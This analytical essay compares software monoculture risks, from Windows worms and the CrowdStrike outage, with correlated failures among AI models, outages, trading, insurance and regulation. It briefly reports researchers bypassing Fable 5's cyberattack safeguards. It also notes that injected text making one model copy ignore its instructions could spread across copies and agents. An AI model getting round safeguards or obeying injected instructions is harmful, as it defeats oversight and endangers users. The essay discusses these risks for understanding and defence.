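Computer security specialists were arguing about the Microsoft Windows monoculture long before employers screened applicants with language models. Two decades of failures have since tested their arguments. The largest came in July 2024, when a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

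### The case against Windows

*CyberInsecurity*, a paper by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, September 2003), argued that one attack could reach most of the world's computers because nearly all of them ran Windows. It cited estimates that put Windows' market share at 94 to 97 percent. The paper also argued that spare computers protect an organization against random breakdowns, but that only a different kind of computer helps against an attack on a flaw that all the spares have.

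Their evidence was a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. In July 2001, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, according to researchers at CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego. Slammer infected at least 75,000 in January 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Blaster appeared that August, and Microsoft later put its total at 8 million or more.

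The count for Slammer is much lower than the "millions" that Geer and colleagues mention for Slammer and another worm, Nimda. Slammer could infect only computers with a particular Microsoft database program, a small minority of those running Windows, yet it generated enough traffic to disrupt cash machines and airline bookings. A product can therefore cause widespread trouble without dominating its market. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many of the victims hadn't installed it.

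Geer and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- No operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.
- Microsoft should have to offer its Office programs on rival systems, with the same features.
- It should publish the technical details that competitors need to make compatible products.
- Users should be able to sue when security flaws harm them.

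*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, which would have created two monopolies and left users just as dependent on Windows.

The 50 percent cap would have limited the damage from a worm but would not have slowed it enough for anyone to respond. A worm that tries addresses at random spreads at a rate proportional to the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine. The number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. With half as many vulnerable machines, it would have doubled every 17 seconds. The other half of the computers would have kept working, provided the network did too.

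Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft. The firm said he had released the report without its approval, according to EDRi, a European digital rights group. Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any role, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* questioned the authors' independence because they had published with a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft. That is a reason to be wary of the report's proposed remedies, several of which would have helped Microsoft's competitors, but it matters less for the account of how worms spread.

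### What the critics replied

Most businesses did nothing because they judged that diversifying would cost more than it was worth, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. Bradner (2004) called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant", because a buyer could hardly find more than three operating systems for personal computers. RedMonk (2003), an industry analyst firm, said that a company with two systems would have to watch for flaws in both, and that keeping one system patched would also reduce the danger.

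Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, had partly changed his mind by 2010, when he argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security) that one system set up by experts is much safer than two set up by people who know each less well. He added that two systems are little better than one, since a crop's resilience comes from hundreds of varieties, and that a network is about as secure as its weakest part.

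Whether a second system helps depends on what the owner wants to protect. Suppose each system independently has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw in a given year. A hospital that needs some computers to keep running is safer with two systems, because the chance that an attacker can stop all of them falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. But a second system makes a bank more exposed if its secrets are accessible from any machine, since the chance that at least one system is open to attack rises from 10 percent to 19 percent.

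Identical machines can also help defend one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that copies of the same program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks. When one copy detects a problem, it warns the others, which protects them only if the warning reaches them before the attack does.

Buyers who choose different brands may still get the same component. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a free encryption library that many otherwise unrelated websites and devices used. *Dangers of Consolidation* (Birman, 2014) explains that developers assume the most widely used component is the best, so it becomes even more widely used, and a bug in it then puts every system that uses it at risk.

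### Which attacks diversity stops

The US Air Force had to make this choice in 2007, when it was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on the workshop that he and Kenneth Birman, both Cornell computer scientists, wrote up for it. They sorted attacks by the kind of weakness each one uses:

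| Attack | Weakness | Same system everywhere | Several different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A setting that an administrator or user got wrong | Safer, because experts can check one setup carefully | Riskier, because there are more setups to get wrong |
| Technology | A flaw in the software itself | Riskier, because every machine has the flaw | Safer, because the attack works on only some machines |
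| Trust | A machine accepts requests from a neighbour that an attacker controls | No cure | Riskier, because the attacker can enter through any of several flaws |

Workshop participants advised the Air Force to go ahead, mainly because they believed attackers most often got in through configuration mistakes. They had no figures to confirm this but thought the National Security Agency might. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once those mistakes were fixed, so they recommended artificial diversity as a second defence.

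Artificial diversity makes copies of one program differ in ways users never notice. Many attacks depend on knowing where in memory a program keeps a particular item. Windows Vista placed parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so an attack written for one machine would usually crash another instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture with this kind of automated variation was a sensible defence.

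Schneider sets out the method's limits. It works only some of the time, and it turns a break-in into a crash, which is little help to an air force that needs the computer in combat. It also can't fix a flawed standard, such as a rule for how web pages run downloaded code, because every compatible program has to follow the standard.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version on the same input and uses the majority answer. Separately written versions should differ more deeply than copies of one program with shuffled memory. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

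*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked alone from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

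The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. To find how often two or more should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson started from each program's own failure rate and calculated

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) works this out at about 127 inputs in the million. The real number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

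Studying at different universities didn't prevent shared faults. Each one that Knight and Leveson first examined appeared in programs from both universities. About half of all the faults they found affected two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot a case in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct.

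They concluded that N-version programming is less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests, and two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem, even though they came from different companies' models and were written in different programming languages.

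Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and voting is good at overruling a lone bad program. Voting did not help when two of the three programs had made the same geometry mistake. The programs from OpenAI's Codex never failed, so any one of them would have done better than the average group of three.

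Engineers can also use a second program to raise an alarm rather than to choose an answer. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the movable panels on the wings. If they disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. This works where stopping is safe, but it misses any mistake that both programs make.

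### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. To recognise new threats, Falcon regularly downloads small files that describe the behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because in the tests and in the first rules of this type the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read past the end of its list.

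CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so they crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. McKenzie's *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard* points out that some of the people who knew how to do this couldn't get into their own computers. About 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

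Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's file hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and some emergency telephone systems failed. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The insurer found that the outage disrupted 124 of these 499 companies, including every airline. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines, according to Claims Journal (2024).

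These figures come from a model that the insurer ran within days, and they leave out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States and the knock-on effects on customers. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the loss, and two other estimates of the insured loss in Fortune (2024) ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion.

### Market share, privileged access and updates

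Market share alone does not fully capture the risk of a software monoculture. CrowdStrike had about 15 percent of the security software market in 2023, according to Firstpost, far below the 50 percent cap that Geer and colleagues wanted for operating systems. But its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500, and many ran services that other people depend on. A share measured across the whole economy can hide near-total dependence in one sector. In *Consequences of Compliance*, Nolan (2024) asks whether all the hospitals in a region should use the same software, since an outage could then leave none of them able to take another's patients.

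The crash was so severe because Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program has direct access to the machine. When an ordinary program tries to read memory it shouldn't, Windows closes that program and keeps running. If Falcon had run as an ordinary program, the same mistake would probably have left millions of computers working but unmonitored. Security companies want kernel access because it lets their software see and block almost anything. Microsoft said an understanding with the European Commission had prevented it from moving security software out of the kernel, but the Commission disputed this. In 2025 Microsoft previewed a way for security software to work outside the kernel, according to OODA Loop.

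CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone at once, without letting customers delay it. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* argues that the outage would have been minor if the company had sent the file to 1 percent of users first, then 10 percent, then everyone. One percent of the machines that crashed is 85,000, and Nolan notes that engineers can usually see a failure this bad within minutes. A test on a single machine with a real value in the last field would have caught the fault before any customer received the file.

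Staging delays protection for most customers. If the first group gets an update an hour before everyone else, the other 99 percent spend that hour unprotected against whatever the update detects. An hour is too long against a fast worm like Slammer, but for most threats the delay is a small drawback for the precaution. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the outage and gave customers control over when they receive updates.

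Halving CrowdStrike's market share would have roughly halved the number of crashed machines. Staging the release could have prevented 99 percent of the crashes, and keeping Falcon out of the kernel might have prevented nearly all of them. Falcon's kernel access and the way CrowdStrike released updates therefore explain more of the damage than its market share does. Still, in a sector like aviation, a second supplier could have kept some companies flying.

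### Whether compliance rules chose the product

McKenzie describes how regulation led banks to buy CrowdStrike indirectly, without any regulator ordering them to. A handbook for American bank examiners lists a dozen methods that banks should consider against malicious software, but names no vendor. Banks hire consultants to write the risk assessment that examiners will read, and the consultants recommend monitoring software for every machine because it addresses what the examiners ask about. CrowdStrike was good at writing the documents that such buyers need. Nolan goes further and says compliance created a captive market for CrowdStrike and a few competitors.

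A 2021 presidential order also told federal civilian agencies to adopt this type of software, and Bagley (2023), a CrowdStrike executive, praised the resulting programme in a statement to Congress.

The pattern of damage is consistent with this explanation, since Parametrix found that airlines, healthcare and banking, all heavily regulated, suffered most. But these industries also rely on large numbers of Windows desktop computers. Software companies suffered less, mainly because their servers tend to run Linux, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux machines never used the faulty file. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare regulated and unregulated companies with similar computers. Rules gave buyers a reason to install this type of software everywhere, and probably increased the number of machines running it. It is less clear that they favoured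 CrowdStrike over its rivals, except by rewarding companies that were good at paperwork. Outside audits could give established AI providers the same advantage.

### What carries over to AI models

Knight and Leveson's result applies most directly to AI, since models from different companies also share far more errors than chance would produce. The lesson on privileged access applies to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. A bad update to an agent with permission to make payments or delete records can do damage before anyone reads its output, whereas the same update to a model that only drafts letters produces bad letters. Companies can limit an agent's permissions whichever provider they choose.

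Staged updates also help with AI, but they catch fewer problems. A computer crash is obvious within minutes, while a model whose judgment has become slightly worse keeps producing answers that look normal. Suppose an update raises a lender's wrongful rejections from 5 to 5.5 percent, and the first stage covers 10,000 applications. The lender would see about 550 wrongful rejections instead of 500, when chance alone moves the number by about 22. It could barely detect the change, and only if it knew which rejections were wrong, which may take years to find out. Providers would have to test each new version on cases with known answers before release, and customers would need to be able to stay on the old version while they run their own tests.

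A faulty model should be easier to repair when it runs on the provider's computers, because the provider can restore the previous version for everyone without sending technicians to millions of machines. Decisions based on its output are harder to undo. A lender would have to find the applicants it wrongly refused, some of whom will have borrowed elsewhere or given up.

Worms are a weaker analogy for AI models, which don't normally infect one another. However, a text that tricks one copy of a model into ignoring its instructions should work on the other copies, and an agent that reads messages from other agents could pass that text on. The workshop's warning about trust then applies, because adding different models to a group of agents that accept each other's requests gives an attacker more ways in.

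Artificial diversity has no close equivalent for AI models. Moving a program's data around in memory doesn't change its output, so a company can do it to every copy without affecting users. A change large enough to alter a model's mistakes would probably alter some of its correct answers too, and the company would have to test each variant separately.

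## When AI services fail at the same time

AI services have already failed together several times, though no such failure is known to have cost nearly as much as the CrowdStrike outage. Rival services can stop at the same time because they depend on the same cloud, network or data centre, or they can keep running and make the same bad decision.

*The AI resilience challenge*, a November 2026 report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, centers on this distinction. It calls the first risk concentration and the second correlation, according to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026). Correlation may show up only as a pattern of complaints, claims or lawsuits at companies with no common supplier. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, so most of the interviewees work for an insurer. The researchers did not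 measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The report is therefore more useful for understanding how a joint failure could happen than for estimating how likely one is.

### Suppliers that rival services share

A failure at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 is a confirmed case of one supplier cutting off competing AI services. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A database change doubled the size of a file Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's software, which then crashed on machines around the world. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or a long list of unrelated sites, although nothing was wrong with the models. Someone who paid for both ChatGPT and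 Claude might have been unable to open either.

AI services can also fail together when they share a cloud provider. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) lists two cloud failures that AI users noticed in October 2025, at Amazon on the 20th and at Microsoft on the 29th. The Amazon failure took down Perplexity, which offers models from several developers but ran on Amazon's cloud.

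A supplier's automatic defences can prolong an outage. On 23 July 2026 a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service first recovered after three and a half hours. Then, according to OpenAI (2026), the provider's automatic defences against malicious floods of traffic caused a second disruption, and full recovery took almost seven hours.

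### The outages of 3 September 2026

On a Thursday morning in September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compares the companies' incident records. The table combines those times with others from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and from Pulsetic's copies of two status entries, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). All times are in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

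| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Affected products | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Claude.ai, Claude Code, Cowork, API | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | Website, apps, American API | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:55 | ChatGPT and Codex, for some users | A routing error |

Ticong counts 93 minutes in which all three services were affected, from the start of OpenAI's trouble to Claude's recovery. OpenAI had applied a fix by 15:50, so the three were probably failing badly at the same time for 67 minutes at most. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's public record shows no incident that day.

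Grok's European API kept working, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*. An American business allowed to send its data to Europe might therefore have been better off using the same model in another region as a backup than using another company's model.

Journalists looked for a common cause and did not find one. At the time, none of the three companies publicly linked its outage to another's. CircleID adds that Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents.

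A shared cause is most plausible for Grok and Claude, because the trouble in Memphis could have affected both. xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes Grok, apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage without naming them. Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The price for Anthropic's capacity there and at Colossus 2 is $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

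The timing also suggests a shared cause. If two unrelated outages began at random moments in the same eight-hour working day, they would start within seven minutes of each other only about 3 percent of the time. But people calculate such odds only after noticing a coincidence, so the figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic named no outside supplier. It also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a failure in Memphis would not necessarily have stopped Claude.

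If the Memphis site was the cause, two rivals with separately trained models were both relying on it, and one was renting from the other. A buyer could not tell this from market shares in AI models.

### When users overload the backup

Another possible explanation is that people who could not use Grok or Claude rushed to OpenAI. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users on the social network X suggested this, and it fits the timing, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. The outages would then be connected even if the companies had no supplier in common.

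Whether the remaining services can cope depends on their spare capacity and on the size of the service that failed. Let s be the failed service's share of total demand, and u the fraction of their capacity that the others were already using. The share of the failed service's users that the others can take on is

(1 − s) × (1/u − 1) ÷ s

Suppose every provider normally runs at 80 percent of capacity. If a service with 20 percent of demand stops, the others can take all of its users. If it had half of demand, they could take only a quarter of its users before becoming overloaded. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of business spending on model APIs. If its share of demand is roughly the same, its rivals could absorb about a fifth of its users.

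Market concentration weakens backups even when every company keeps the same proportion of its capacity spare. This harm is separate from shared mistakes. A sixth provider adds very little protection against errors that all models make, but its spare computers are as useful in an outage as any other provider's.

An overloaded provider can avoid a second outage by making users wait or by serving its existing customers first. Automatic switching makes this harder, because thousands of companies' programs may redirect their requests within seconds and keep retrying any that fail. People react more slowly. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a log of service problems on campus, shows that the university added Claude to its notice about OpenAI two hours after Claude's errors began. Until then, the notice would not have warned anyone at Duke who had turned to Claude as a backup.

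In June 2024, ChatGPT was down for almost three hours, and Claude and Perplexity had shorter problems the same morning. Users moving between services could explain the overlap, but Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) raised the possibility of a wider infrastructure fault.

The evidence for overload in September 2026 is weak. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can happen without extra traffic, although a surge might also expose one. American offices were opening at the time, so demand would have been rising anyway. Comparing OpenAI's traffic in those 80 minutes with its traffic on an ordinary Thursday would help separate the two explanations.

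### Counting disruption days

AI outages seem to be getting more common, but the best-known figures exaggerate the trend. Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, analysed 471 days of American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the total number of disruption days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

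These counts of complaints are a poor measure of downtime. A ten-minute fault at noon may prompt more complaints than two hours of trouble at night. Complaints also grow with the number of users. Suppose a service's median is 20 reports a day, so a day needs more than 200 to count as a disruption day, and a brief fault leads one user in 10,000 to complain. If the service grows from 1 million users to 5 million, the same fault produces 500 reports instead of 100, and the day now counts as a disruption day although the service is no less reliable.

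Ookla's threshold of ten times a service's median daily reports affects Claude the most. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, and those months make up about two-fifths of the period. They lower its median to the level of a quiet day after July, so Claude could pass the threshold much more easily once it was popular. ChatGPT had four of the five largest days for any AI service, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its high median kept its number of disruption days low.

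Some of the increase may still be real. The three services other than Claude had 12 disruption days in early 2026, at least double their number a year earlier. Advanced Television also reports that ChatGPT's usual level of complaints fell over the year to April.

The totals also don't show whether services fail together, because two services disrupted on the same date count as two disruption days. Claude was disrupted on 39 of the quarter's 90 days. If outages were unrelated, about five of the other services' 12 disruption days would have coincided with Claude's. A much larger overlap would be evidence of shared suppliers or overload, and Ookla has the daily figures needed to check.

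### When working models make the same trade

In finance, AI services can fail together without an outage. If many firms ask similar models what to do when prices fall, they may all sell at once, which pushes prices down further and makes more selling look wiser.

Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, each has a 20 percent chance of selling it on a bad day, and the market can absorb five sellers but not six. If the funds decide independently, six or more will sell on about 0.6 percent of bad days. If they all follow one model, all ten will sell on 20 percent of bad days. The average amount of selling is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked at each fund separately would see no difference.

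In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned of herding and fire sales in its annual report of June 2024. Both warnings were forecasts, and no market crash is yet known to have come from firms sharing a foundation model.

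In August 2007 several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suffered sudden, heavy losses at the same time, while the wider market barely moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. It lost almost 7 percent in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They inferred that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, which hurt every fund with similar holdings and led others to sell too. The funds had separately arrived at similar strategies, much as competing developers arrive at similar models. As far as anyone knows, they were not using the same software.

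Language models could repeat this because trades depend on forecasts, and in Spiro's test the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. But few financial firms let AI act alone. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms in 2024, only 2 percent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. A human who must approve each trade can refuse it, though people under pressure may just accept the model's advice.

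*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested language models in a trading game that earlier researchers had designed to study herding in people. The models relied more on their own private information than human players had and copied other traders less, which could mean fewer bubbles. But a model that ignores the crowd can still give every client the same advice, which is why the ten funds in the bond example sell together without copying one another.

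Better models could also make individual firms safer. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) include better risk management and asset allocation among AI's potential benefits for finance. A fund that sees trouble coming can sell early and avoid a loss, but if all funds try to sell at the same moment, they may not find buyers.

### What joint failure means for insurers

Insurers face the same problem because they count on their customers' losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 companies depend on one model that fails in one year out of 100, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the model fails, which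 could bankrupt it even if its premiums would comfortably cover independent losses.

Zurich and St. Gallen sort AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The first contains limited, well-understood losses, which existing policies can in principle cover. A failure like Cloudflare's would probably belong in the second, where the cause is identifiable but many companies suffer at once. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and have unclear liability. The fourth contains systemic losses whose size and causes are largely unknowable in advance. For especially large systemic losses, their report suggests schemes that split the cost between insurers and governments, as some countries already do for terrorism and natural disasters.

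It also proposes watching the insurance market for early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable, such as rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. New exclusions, at least, were not yet common in August 2026. Cueto cites a Reuters report that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

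## What regulators gain from having few companies to watch

Having only a few AI companies to watch makes a regulator's work easier, although insurers worry when all their customers depend on the same few. A small staff can get to know a handful of companies well, and one order can change what millions of people use. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide within hours.

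### Audits, incident reports and repairs

Few people can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities. A regulator with 60 of them could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only 2 to each of thirty. A team of 20 could follow a model through training and try to break its safeguards, while a team of 2 would mostly review documents from the company.

Companies already limit early access to a few testers. A British minister told the House of Lords that the UK's AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the US government earlier access to some models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. A start-up with 15 employees would struggle to offer this to one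 government, let alone several.

Large providers can also notice and report rare faults sooner. If a fault affects one request in 100,000, a provider that handles 10 million requests a day will see about 100 cases daily and may recognise a pattern. If a hundred companies hosted the same model and split those requests evenly, each would see about one case a day and might dismiss it as a fluke. The regulator would have to combine their reports to find the problem.

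Fixes also spread faster when the provider runs the model itself. If many companies host their own copies, each has to install the fix, and some won't. The Slammer worm, for example, infected servers whose owners hadn't installed a patch that was already available.

Hedden and Raghavan think a shared algorithm has a similar advantage in hiring. If all employers use one ranking, an auditor knows where to look when a group of applicants does badly. When employers use separate rankings, the result also depends on who hires first. Suppose two firms have one job each, and Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, B goes without a job, but if Firm 2 hires first, C does, so an auditor can't explain the outcome from either ranking alone. Correcting bias in a shared ranking also corrects it for every employer.

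The auditor still has to examine selection rates for each position, because racial gaps in individual positions may not show up in a vendor's overall rates, as happened at pymetrics.

Regulators also find it harder to judge a company when there are very few others to compare it with. If a developer claims that nobody could build a stronger safeguard, the best evidence against that claim is a rival that has built one.

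### Fewer rivals in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave a mathematical argument for having fewer developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a precaution level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

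The teams' choices also depend on e, their enmity toward each other. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each one chooses

s = μ ÷ (n × e)

up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five teams each choose s = 0.4. The risk of disaster therefore rises from zero to 60 percent. A team benefits from its own precautions only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field, but a little extra speed improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

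The model gives these risks of disaster when e is 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill varies a lot (μ = 5). The winner of a larger field is then likely to be more skilled, so it can take more precautions and still win.

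Making rivals less hostile would also lower the risk. In the first case, five teams would take full precautions if their enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the same result as removing three of them. A law that made every team take the same precautions would help too, because no team could get ahead by skipping them. In the model, the first team to finish decides the outcome for everyone, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold competing AI systems for years. The model is therefore better evidence about a final race to a decisive technology than about today's market.

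### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's protections, and the government learned of it.

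At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

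On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this as partly undoing the restrictions. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The government did not publish the order, but officials gave reporters several reasons for it. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the reported bypass had alarmed the administration, that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release, and that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences. The Commerce Secretary's letter said that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

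The two sides disagree about how the company responded. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replies that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A person close to Anthropic also told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

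Anthropic then gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, also argued in an open letter that Anthropic's models were only an incremental advance over rivals.

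The episode shows how quickly a government can control a model that runs on a few companies' computers. The government stopped Fable 5 three days after release by writing to one company. It could act that quickly because few companies were involved and because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the computers that ran the model. A letter to Moonshot could not have recalled the copies of its open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

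The episode is much weaker evidence that the shutdown made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have switched to another model that evening. To block the ability, the government would have had to restrict every model that had it. Writing to three companies would have been easy enough, but the R Street Institute points out that the government put no similar controls on the other models.

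The repair better supports the case for concentration. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It protected every user of Fable 5 as soon as the model returned, but it also blocks more of their harmless coding requests than the old one did.

### What the shutdown cost users

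Foreign governments discovered that being able to test an American model did not let them keep it running. Britain's early access to both models had given it information about their risks but no say over the shutdown. It asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump put the odds at "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

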